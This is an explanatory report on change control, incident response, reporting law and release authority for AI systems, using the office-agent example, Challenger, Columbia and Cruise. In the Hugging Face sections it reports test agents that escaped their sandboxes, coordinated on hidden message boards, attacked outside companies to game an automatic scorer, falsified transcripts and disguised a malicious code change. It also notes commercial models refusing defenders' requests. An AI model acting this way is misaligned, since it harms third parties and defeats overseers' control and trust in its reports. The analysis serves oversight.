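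In the trial, comparison with the fixed reference sent one version to review even though it detected 70.2 per cent, well above the minimum. The system approved the next version, which detected 69.7 per cent, although under the same tolerance it apparently should have gone to review too. The limits were only illustrative, but the result suggests that the approval rules need testing as well as the model. The system also judges the released model separately from its proposed replacement, which is useful because the current version may be unsafe even after a bad update is rejected.

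Changes of different kinds can also combine. Suppose the office agent's developer extends its memory in June, lets it send more outside messages per session in July, admits larger firms in August and adds a new file search in September. Each change makes a leak 20 per cent more likely, and the company allows up to 25 per cent for any one change. If the effects multiply, the total is

1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 2.07

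The expected leak rate rises from 2 to about 4.1 in 100,000 outside messages, which exceeds the safety case's limit of 3. The true figure could be higher, because an outdated permission does more damage when the agent writes to more outsiders. Four reviewers could each have made a reasonable decision without anyone considering the September agent as a whole.

### A change plan for the office agent

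The developer can avoid this by comparing every update with the May version until the next full review. Its plan could use the FDA's three-part structure.

Once a month, the team may retrain the same base model on new conversations, using the same rewards, and reword the standing instructions. The weights stay frozen between releases. The agent's memory may store preferences but not permissions.

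Under the protocol, the team tests each update with customers' real memories, up to six months old. The tests must exclude conversations used in training.

| Test | May result | Limit for later updates |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong attachments in a replay of one million past messages | 100 | At most 120 |
| Missed warnings in 10,000 simulated deadlines | 1 | At most 4 |
| Refusals of 1,000 harmful requests | 980 | At least 970 |
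| Unauthorised deletions in 10,000 sessions | 0 | 0, or the update ships without permission to delete |
| Time for a trial rollback | 40 minutes | At most 4 hours |

Five people also spend a day using the update. If two of them object to its behaviour, the team holds the update back regardless of its scores. An update that passes goes through the usual stages of release.

Even if users missed one wrong file in four, 120 wrong attachments would produce a leak rate no higher than 3 in 100,000. The limits allow for some chance variation. An update exactly as good as May's would break one of the first three limits about 4 per cent of the time, causing one unnecessary hold every two years or so. An update that attached 150 wrong files per million messages would have less than a 1 per cent chance of passing the first test.

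The team may retrain a failed update and test it once more. Unlimited attempts would defeat the purpose, because a faulty version with a 5 per cent chance of passing has a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten tries. Any of the following triggers a full review:

- an update fails twice, or causes a serious failure during its staged release
- the team wants a new tool, permission, base model or training reward
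- the agent is to serve firms with more than 1,000 staff or keep memories for more than six months
- twelve months have passed since the last full review

The plan also needs an exception for emergencies. If outsiders are already using a security hole, customers should not have to wait 18 days for the repair. The team may ship it after a shorter test if it changes nothing else, and must finish the remaining tests within two days. CrowdStrike also had an urgent reason for sending its files to everyone at once, so even an emergency repair should go to only 1 per cent of customers for the first hour.

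## Responding to incidents and learning from them

Even a careful change plan lets some faults through. When one harms a customer, people have to act within hours on incomplete information, so the developer should decide beforehand who does what.

Suppose that, despite the change plan, the office agent sends the autumn prices to Anna, the consultant who has joined a rival bidder. The plan kept permissions out of the agent's memory, but in March the agent stored the preference "likes Anna to have prices promptly". In September it drafts a message to her with the prices attached and a note about this preference, and the user approves the message.

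### From the first complaint to the restart

The response begins when somebody detects the problem, here when the customer phones after losing the tender. Whoever takes the call records the time and passes the case to someone authorized to switch functions off.

That person's first job is to **contain** the harm, even before anyone knows the cause. For every customer, the team stops the agent from using stored preferences to choose recipients. If nobody could tell which function was at fault, the team would have to switch off more functions and restore each one after clearing it.

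Containment can destroy evidence, so the team also has to preserve records. Rolling back the agent's memory would delete the entry that led to the message. The team copies the memory, session logs and standing instructions to a place where neither the agent nor the people repairing it can alter them. If files are still leaking, the team stops the leak first, then saves what it can.

The developer should **tell those affected** on the same day. The customer needs to know which file went out, who received it and what the team does not yet know. Waiting for a full explanation would delay the customer in asking Anna to delete the file. A search then finds 300 other memories in which a preference works like a permission. In 12 of these cases the agent has already sent something, and the developer should tell those customers the same day too.

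The team can now investigate why its test missed the entry. The test only searched memories for words such as "may" and "allowed". The team makes the agent ignore any stored entry that names a recipient, rather than adding words to the list, because the agent can phrase a permission in more ways than a list could cover.

The team tests the repair by replaying the September session from the saved memory, then sessions from the 300 others. If none fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 100 on the share of such memories that still cause trouble. Before seeing these results, the team wrote down its conditions for resuming: a clean replay, a call to all 12 customers, and approval from someone who did not work on the repair. Once these are met, the team restores the function to 1 per cent of customers first.

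### Why "human error" ends an inquiry too early

The user approved the message to Anna. The developer could accurately call this human error, but that finding would be almost useless. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argues that what people did usually made sense to them at the time, and that an investigator has to find out why. The user saw a familiar name, a note saying that the message matched their wishes, and no sign that Anna had changed employers. Blaming this user won't make users more attentive, but the developer can change the note and show the recipient's employer.

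"Misconfiguration" has the same defect. After Meta's Muse model hacked another company in August 2026, Meta said that a misconfiguration during tests by the security firm Irregular had let the model reach the internet, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. An investigator would still want to know why one wrong setting was enough to let the model online and who should have checked it before the run. Correcting the setting also doesn't change the model's behaviour, so the investigator would need to find out why it attacked a real company once it was online.

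Many software firms, including Google and Etsy, hold blameless reviews, in which staff can describe what they did without being punished for honest mistakes. Without that assurance, the engineer who knows most about a failure has the most reason to keep quiet. Anyone who destroys evidence or knowingly takes a serious and unjustified risk is still accountable, and so is the organisation. For example, if managers knew that a memory test was weak and postponed a better one, the review should record that decision and their reasons. Concluding only that "communication could have been better" spares people's feelings but doesn't identify anything to fix.

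### Who noticed the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. Readers can use OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Hugging Face's disclosure to trace what people at both companies knew.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent use an unauthorised message board, and agents reach the internet | The leaders who later handled the July alerts did not know how significant this was |
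| 27 June | OpenAI's responders traced a security alert to agents using such a board during a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of a shared software service | OpenAI took the service offline, saved its storage, blocked the known route and rebuilt it. Tests resumed on 7 July. |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face detected an intrusion | It closed the way in, replaced credentials, told law enforcement and went public on 16 July |
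| 19 July | OpenAI's monitors flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests, connected the two cases on 20 July and went public the next day |

OpenAI's staff saw the first warning signs, but Hugging Face was the first to recognise an attack. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data were safe. Three days later OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. Without those files, the two companies might have gone on investigating the same attack separately.

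How long OpenAI took to realise that its own models were responsible depends on where the count starts. The Decoder counted at least a week from the first problematic behaviour. CyberScoop, writing after the technical report came out, dated the start of the behaviour to more than two months before the breach. OpenAI made the connection nine days after the first intrusion into Hugging Face's systems and 69 days after the first note on the message board.

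Blame for letting the test continue on 27 June should not fall only on the on-call staff. They were judging a security alert during a hacking test, where strange activity is normal, and the observations from May had not led to any general warning. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance, and OpenAI mostly agrees. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings and writes that some of them "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report, published on the same day, uses "could have" instead. The stronger wording is more useful because it implies that somebody had a duty to act and that the company can find out why they did not.

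Containment was also harder than it looked. By 23 July staff had reported that every job involving the internal model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running. A company can stop only the copies it knows about, so it needs a current list of all copies before an incident.

Hugging Face's investigators wanted language models to help them read more than 17,000 recorded actions. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure — July 2026* (2026), the commercial models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. The company instead ran a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, which also kept stolen credentials from leaving its systems. It advises other defenders to choose and check such a model before they need one.

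### METR's investigation and its independence

OpenAI also let two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spend six days at the company, over three visits, studying what its agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They were supposed to be working separately, but they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

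Much of this began with tasks that the agents could not complete. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. OpenAI says that those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. It considers looking up solutions online a primary driver of the attack. METR, however, found that within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers. It thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer had no such check, so the attack did not improve any scores.

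The difference affects which fix would work better. Restricting access to the answers would have done little to stop agents that already had them. OpenAI's plan to reward models for reporting a broken task, or for stopping safely, better addresses the cause METR identified.

Critics doubt that METR's work was independent. OpenAI set the dates and the questions. The scope left out the earlier episodes in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and repairs. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, although METR reports that the text marks every redaction important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing. It acknowledges that some drafting choices were influenced by the possibility that a critical report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stands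 by its findings.

The investigation also had technical limits. The investigators could not experiment on the internal model that had led the attack. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents. These agents ran mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. One of them did not make clear that an agent it was analysing had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code.

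METR's report is strong evidence about what the agents did during those days in July, and much of it is unwelcome to OpenAI. It provides no evidence about why OpenAI took so long to notice, because METR was not allowed to investigate that. The US National Transportation Safety Board, by contrast, chooses the scope of its accident investigations and can demand documents by law. Airlines and manufacturers supply experts, but the board writes the conclusions.

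### Two pauses and a recurrence

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal model. It then paused training for two weeks in August and, as it announced at the time, kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. After an agent reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, OpenAI paused again, this time for 11 days.

Each response had addressed the previous failure too narrowly. On 5 July, staff blocked the route that agents had used to gain control of the shared service, but did not consider what agents stuck on an unsolvable task would try next. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight, by the times in OpenAI's report. By that afternoon they had a new message board. Before restarting the full set of tests, staff could have tested for the original failure by running the same model on the same unsolvable tasks in a sealed copy of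 the rebuilt environment, with people watching.

The August response was much broader but also had gaps. OpenAI's technical report describes two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work. The Straits Times attributes the September access to a configuration error. Either the run lacked one of the layers or the error bypassed both. Checking the live settings could have revealed either problem. Staff were also slow to stop the run despite the new 30-minute rule, and an unannounced drill in August might have exposed that weakness.

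Before the second restart, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the results, which OpenAI disclosed on 23 October. The agents escaped, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across the barriers between them. This was the right test, because it reproduced the kinds of failure seen in July without simply repeating the route used then. OpenAI repaired what the agents had found and resumed training and internal use on 1 October. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That finding doesn't rule out routes that take more effort, or routes on which the monitors would notice an agent but people might again be slow to stop it.

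OpenAI's first inquiry was also too narrow. It centred on an attack that somebody else had discovered. In July the company found that its agents had compromised credentials on four platforms besides Hugging Face. A wider review of past activity then led it to notify more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Some of these cases may have been trivial, but most of the organisations learned of theirs only because OpenAI later searched for similar behaviour. Anthropic made a comparable search in July, reviewing 141,000 test runs, and found that Claude had hacked three organisations.

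### Cruise and the Medicare portal

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision, and the taxi began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise met regulators the day after the crash, but its staff played a video of it over a poor internet connection and did not mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before those meetings. It found that staff had meant to show the dragging through the video without describing it. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not conclude that the staff at the meetings had set out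 to deceive.

California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. In 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty for incomplete crash reports, and then a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December. Cruise recalled 950 cars to repair the software fault, but regaining regulators' trust was much harder.

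OpenAI failed to give timely notice of access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access took place in June 2026, but the notice came only in September. Such a delay includes the time it takes to discover the access and the time it takes to tell the victim. A developer with thousands of agents may need weeks to discover the access, and the remedy is better monitoring. Once it has discovered the access, it has little excuse for taking long to tell the victim, since a useful first notice needs only the date, the system and the accounts involved. Both kinds of delay harm the victim, because after three months the people running a portal may no longer have the logs they need to check what an agent saw.

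KTVU reports that Google's Gemini model hacked into three companies in May 2026, and that Google disclosed this in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. If companies wait to disclose incidents until journalists ask about them, outsiders cannot treat a company's silence as a sign that nothing happened.

A company can guard against both kinds of failure by using a fixed form for the first notice. The notice would open with the worst known effect, then state when the event happened, when the company found out, and what it still does not know. Such a form would have required Cruise's staff to write that the car dragged a woman along the road.

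### Why pilots report their own mistakes

The aviation industry began collecting safety warnings after a crash that one could have prevented. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their approach clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United told its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

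The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began to run what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It has since received more than two million reports. Three features make people willing to use it:

- **Confidentiality.** NASA's analysts may phone the reporter for details, but they then remove names and other identifying facts and return the part of the form that carries the name.
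- **Limited immunity.** A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and it lapses if the pilot has committed another violation in the past five years.
- **A neutral host.** The analysts include experienced pilots and controllers, who can recognise a hazard and alert the people able to remove it.

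The system cannot measure how often mistakes occur, because people choose what to report. It is good at revealing hazards before they kill anyone.

AI has several incident databases, but none combines a neutral host, confidentiality and immunity for people who report. The AI Incident Database, public since 2020, relies mainly on news stories and submissions from the public, while the OECD's monitor gathers press reports automatically. Both have reasonably neutral hosts, but they cannot offer immunity or promise much confidentiality about events already in the news, so they record few of the near misses that happen inside companies. In 2024 MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, started a scheme in which companies share anonymised incidents. It offers some confidentiality but cannot protect anyone from a regulator or an employer.

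OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026 shows why it matters who employs the people who investigate incidents. Two of the three had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak wrote that the company gave only one reason, the way he had communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also alleged misconduct beyond sharing information with an outside firm, and denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns (thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

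Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. That uncertainty alone is a reason for a colleague who has noticed something alarming in a log to say nothing. Under aviation's rules, that colleague would know in advance what he may report, to whom, and what protection he has, although the rules would not settle the dispute.

The aviation system would need some changes to work for AI. A pilot can describe a mistake from memory, but an engineer may need to hand over logs that contain trade secrets or customers' data, so the host would need secure storage and technical staff. Immunity should cover an engineer who reports promptly but not a company that hides the harm.

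### Reporting duties and deadlines

California, New York and the EU have begun to make some reports compulsory.

| Rule | Status | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police |
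| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer learns of the incident or has good reason to believe it occurred | The state |
| The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but signatories use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

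The European code also calls for updates every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The duty in the Act has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later.

OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July. Counting from that day, the reporting deadline would have been 23 July under New York's act, if it had been in force, 25 July under the European code's limit for cybersecurity breaches, and 4 August in California. OpenAI made the attack public on 21 July, before any of these dates. Most of the delay came before 20 July, while the company did not know what its agents had done. A deadline that starts with discovery does not shorten that period, and it may even give companies a reason not to look for incidents.

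It is also unclear whether California's law covered the attack. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require physical injury, death or a catastrophe on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, which might qualify. But the agents were mostly trying to fool the scorer, and a lawyer could argue that a scorer is not a safety control. There is another reason to doubt that Europe's duty applied, because it concerns models on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, but the model that led the attack was never meant for release.

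Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement. Outsiders cannot easily find out whether OpenAI filed a report under SB 53, because the law exempts such reports from public-records requests. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of them each year. These rules protect companies' secrets, but other developers may be unable to recognise the same fault in their own systems from a summary without names or details.

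None of the three sets a deadline for reporting a near miss. OpenAI probably would not have had to report its discoveries of 27 June and 5 July anywhere, even though other developers could have used them to check their own test environments.

The leak of the autumn prices to Anna would also fall outside all these rules. The developer would owe its customer whatever notice their contract requires. If the agent had sent her the salary list instead, European data-protection law would require the developer to tell the customer without undue delay. The customer would then normally have 72 hours to inform the authorities.

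## Deciding who can stop a release

The office agent's change plan lets two uneasy testers hold back an update. But it doesn't specify whether the chief executive can overrule them if the head of sales has promised the update to a large customer and asks to ship it anyway. NASA had a far more elaborate system of launch reviews, and its engineers objected in time, but it still launched the space shuttle Challenger.

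### The Challenger launch decision

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Its two booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. On that cold morning a joint in the right-hand booster leaked, and flame from the leak reached the main fuel tank.

Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, had expected no gas to reach the rings that sealed the joints. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas eroded one. The ring still sealed, so engineers worked out how much erosion it could survive and accepted later damage below that level. In January 1985, a shuttle flew with its seals at about 53°F (12°C), and soot got past the first ring in two joints. That April, gas burned through a first ring and damaged the second. NASA then placed a formal launch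 constraint on the joint, but waived it for every flight that followed. In July, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his managers that the crew could die.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, with temperatures of about 18°F (−8°C) forecast overnight, Thiokol's engineers in Utah recommended on a conference call with NASA not launching with the seals below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch and asked whether it wanted him to wait until April. One of Mulloy's colleagues said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

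The engineers' evidence looked weak because seals had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. But the discussion centred on flights with damage. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, under William Rogers, added the undamaged ones. Seals had suffered damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was

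7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21 ≈ 0.003, or about 1 in 300

That figure slightly exaggerates the evidence because it uses a dividing line chosen after the fact. The records could still have supported the engineers' case, but nobody on the call had put them together.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague argued against launching. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then decided in favour of launching, without polling the engineers. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior man at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, so an executive in Utah signed it.

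Normally the contractor had to show that it was ready to fly, but Boisjoly told the commission that the engineers had to prove beyond doubt that night that the launch was unsafe. Lund testified that they had looked for proof that the motor would fail and could not find it. The NASA officials with the final say never learned of the argument, because the managers below them considered it settled.

### The normalisation of deviance

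In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), based on years of research in NASA's records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that managers followed the rules rather than breaking them and gambling with lives. In her account, the trouble came from a cycle repeated over years. Engineers found and analysed damage that the design did not allow for, a review declared it an acceptable risk, and the next flight returned safely. Each round made the damage seem more normal and became the baseline for judging the next, a process she calls the normalisation of deviance. When Thiokol's engineers argued against launching in January 1986, they had to argue against a long series of their own analyses.

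The safe flights were poor evidence of the shuttle's safety. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a loss put an upper bound of only about 1 in 8 on the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that NASA's managers put that chance at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100.

Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents in complex systems, objected that Vaughan attributed to culture what she should have attributed to power. In his view, managers under pressure to fly overruled engineers who knew better. McDonald's memoir, *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009), is also much harder on the managers than Vaughan is.

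The years of tolerated erosion look like Vaughan's cycle. The half-hour meeting in Utah looks more like Perrow's explanation, since the engineers had never accepted a launch at that temperature and were overruled. The remedy for Vaughan's cycle is to have outsiders compare each result with the original design, while the remedy for the problem Perrow describes is to change who gets to decide.

Vaughan's idea is harder to use before an accident than after one, because engineers have to accept some surprises and nobody calls that deviance when things go well. A developer can at least count how often it makes exceptions to its release limits. Suppose an update to the office agent attaches 130 wrong files in the replay test, against a limit of 120, and the team ships it because no customer complained about the last update. One such waiver may be reasonable, but by the third the team is in effect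 using a new limit that nobody has analysed.

### What the Columbia inquiry found unchanged

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of another shuttle, Columbia, and struck the shuttle's left wing 82 seconds after launch. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. NASA's design rules allowed no debris to hit the shuttle, but foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the 79 flights with usable pictures. Managers had come to treat foam loss as a repair job between flights. After a large piece came off in October 2002, they approved two more launches before the investigation into the cause was finished.

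During Columbia's flight, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing from military or other cameras, but managers did not pursue the requests. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that engineers again had to prove that the situation was unsafe, which they could not do without the pictures.

The board concluded that NASA had never fixed the institutional causes of the Challenger accident. Managers were working towards a space-station deadline of 19 February 2004, and one office had sent out a screensaver that counted down to it. NASA had set up a new safety office after 1986, but much of its staff's funding came from the programmes they were meant to check. The board recommended a separate technical authority, with its own budget, that would control the safety requirements and every waiver. Vaughan worked with the board and helped shape its comparison of the two accidents,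 so the board's support for her theory is not independent, though the safety office's funding and the deadline were matters of record.

### Making it possible to say no

The office agent's developer could let its head of safety hold any release for a week without having to prove that it is dangerous. No release could go out until she signed it. The chief executive could overrule her, but only by giving written reasons that reach the board before customers get the update. Written reasons would have made a difference at NASA, where the people in charge never learned that anyone had objected.

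Her pay and budget should not depend on launch dates, and somebody else should deal with the customer who was promised the update. A safety team that never meets customers, however, can lose sight of how delay harms them. The developer also needs a way to tell whether her power is real. If one update in ten is harmful, as in the April example, the chance that none of twelve monthly updates needs a hold is 28 per cent, and over two years it falls to 8 per cent. If she has not held an update in two years, the board should ask whether she feels able to.

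Junior staff also need protection from retaliation. Thiokol took away McDonald's duties after he testified, and put him in charge of redesigning the joint only after members of Congress threatened its contracts. California's SB 53 now forbids large AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, and requires an anonymous internal channel for their reports. The law covers staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer on another team may not qualify.

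Dissent can also work without a law. In February 2025, safety staff told Dario Amodei that Anthropic's next model might help people make biological weapons, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Amodei delayed the model even though he was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at over $61 billion and rivals were about to launch. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. The staff had not needed to prove the danger first, and the precaution required only a short delay.

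Rewards are harder to design, because people will report trivial flaws if a developer pays for each one. By one well-known account, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun sent champagne to a man who admitted that he might have caused a missile's failure. The gift cost little and showed everyone else that they could safely admit mistakes. In the office agent's case, the tester who found that a blank sheet could wipe out a customer's accounts deserves at least as much credit as whoever shipped the update on time.

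### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The table follows the companies' own safety policies and governance statements from 2025.

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff | The chief executive, or someone he names | The board's safety committee, which can halt a release |
| Anthropic | Staff who assess capabilities and safeguards | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together | The board, which hears of the decision before release |
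| Google DeepMind | Internal safety and responsibility councils | "Appropriate" governance bodies at Google, with no named person | Not specified |

OpenAI's chief executive can reject the advisory group's advice. The strongest check is the board's safety committee, because an October 2025 agreement with Delaware's attorney general lets the committee stop even a release that the company's own thresholds would allow.

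Anthropic requires two people to agree, but both may have reasons to launch. In October 2024 it gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, so the person checking the research also helped lead it. The officer also signs off the risk assessments the company now makes before more powerful training runs, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a further check. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described in 2023 how the founders would cede control of the board to outside experts with a limited financial stake in the company's success. The Trust can choose a majority of directors, but under the original terms a large enough majority of shareholders could change its powers without its consent.

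Google DeepMind's arrangement is the vaguest. Several councils can review a plan, but an outsider cannot tell whose refusal would stop a release.

Formal power can also be weaker than it looks. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The dispute showed how little a board can do if staff and investors will not accept its decision, though it was not about a particular release. Staff could also strengthen a board's position by supporting its decision to hold a release.

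### What competition does to a safety rule

A developer has less reason to wait when a rival is about to launch. In the April example, waiting for a perfect test prevented an expected loss of 5 at a cost of 2. Suppose a competitor will ship the same function this month and take customers worth another 4. Waiting now costs 6, more than the loss it prevents, so the developer releases even though the danger to users has not changed. The competitor is in the same position. Both would be better off if both waited, because neither would lose customers, but neither can count on the other to wait.

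Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and satisfy itself that the adjustment does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". OpenAI reasons that a safeguard may achieve little once the same danger is available elsewhere. Google DeepMind has made a milder version of this point, writing that its measures can protect society only if all relevant companies do something similar.

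A public adjustment is better than a silent one, but OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions are met. The clause also works like the shifting baseline that Ziosi and colleagues warn about. A company with no safeguards could lead OpenAI to lower its standard, a third developer could then point to that new standard, and each of them could truthfully claim to be more careful than somebody else. The promise about overall risk should prevent this, but it is the hardest condition to check.

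Anthropic's original policy went further by requiring the company to pause training if its models outgrew its safety procedures. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reported in 2024 that Amodei hoped the policy would push competitors into similar commitments and eventually inspire binding rules. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies, but Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote in the new policy that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company would still consider a delay if it had a significant lead.

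PC Gamer thought the roadmaps and risk reports that replaced the pledge fell far short of it. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told Time that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Anthropic has a point that a company that drops out of the race cannot influence it. But a pledge to pause matters most when pausing is expensive, and a company free to drop it then has promised very little. Competitors also heard that the first developer to make the promise no longer thought it workable.

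### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* reports that OpenAI researchers had raised the concerns that led to the delay. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

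The decision is good evidence that safety staff at OpenAI can stop a finished product, though the circumstances made this somewhat easier. OpenAI had just paused training after its agents accessed government websites, the announcement came a day before AI executives met President Trump, and customers could go on using GPT-6 Astra. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many earlier models narrowly passed.

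### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026

Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic was holding back too. Press accounts conflated several measures. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, applies the six weeks to the public release of the latest model. But in the passage Johnson quotes from the essay, Amodei gives no fixed length for the release pause. He writes that Anthropic had recently "paused the general release of new frontier models (pushing back some model launches)" until it could improve its misuse classifiers.

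| Measure | What it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Until the classifiers are good enough |
| Limited internal use | One frontier model, which staff could not yet use fully | During further testing and work on monitoring |
| Training delay | Pretraining, the first stage of training, for the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
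| Waiting period | Use of each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable | 14 days after training |

Reports differ on the scope of the release pause. Scripps News says it covers new advanced models in general, while Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says it affects only some of them. Amodei's wording supports a general pause that had so far delayed some launches. Anthropic released two new versions on 9 November, Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations, so the pause either began after that date or did not cover them.

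Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, gives the fullest account of the training delay. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic was moving more than 100 people to safety and security work, in addition to the dozens already moved, and had fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. The company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Smaller research projects were continuing.

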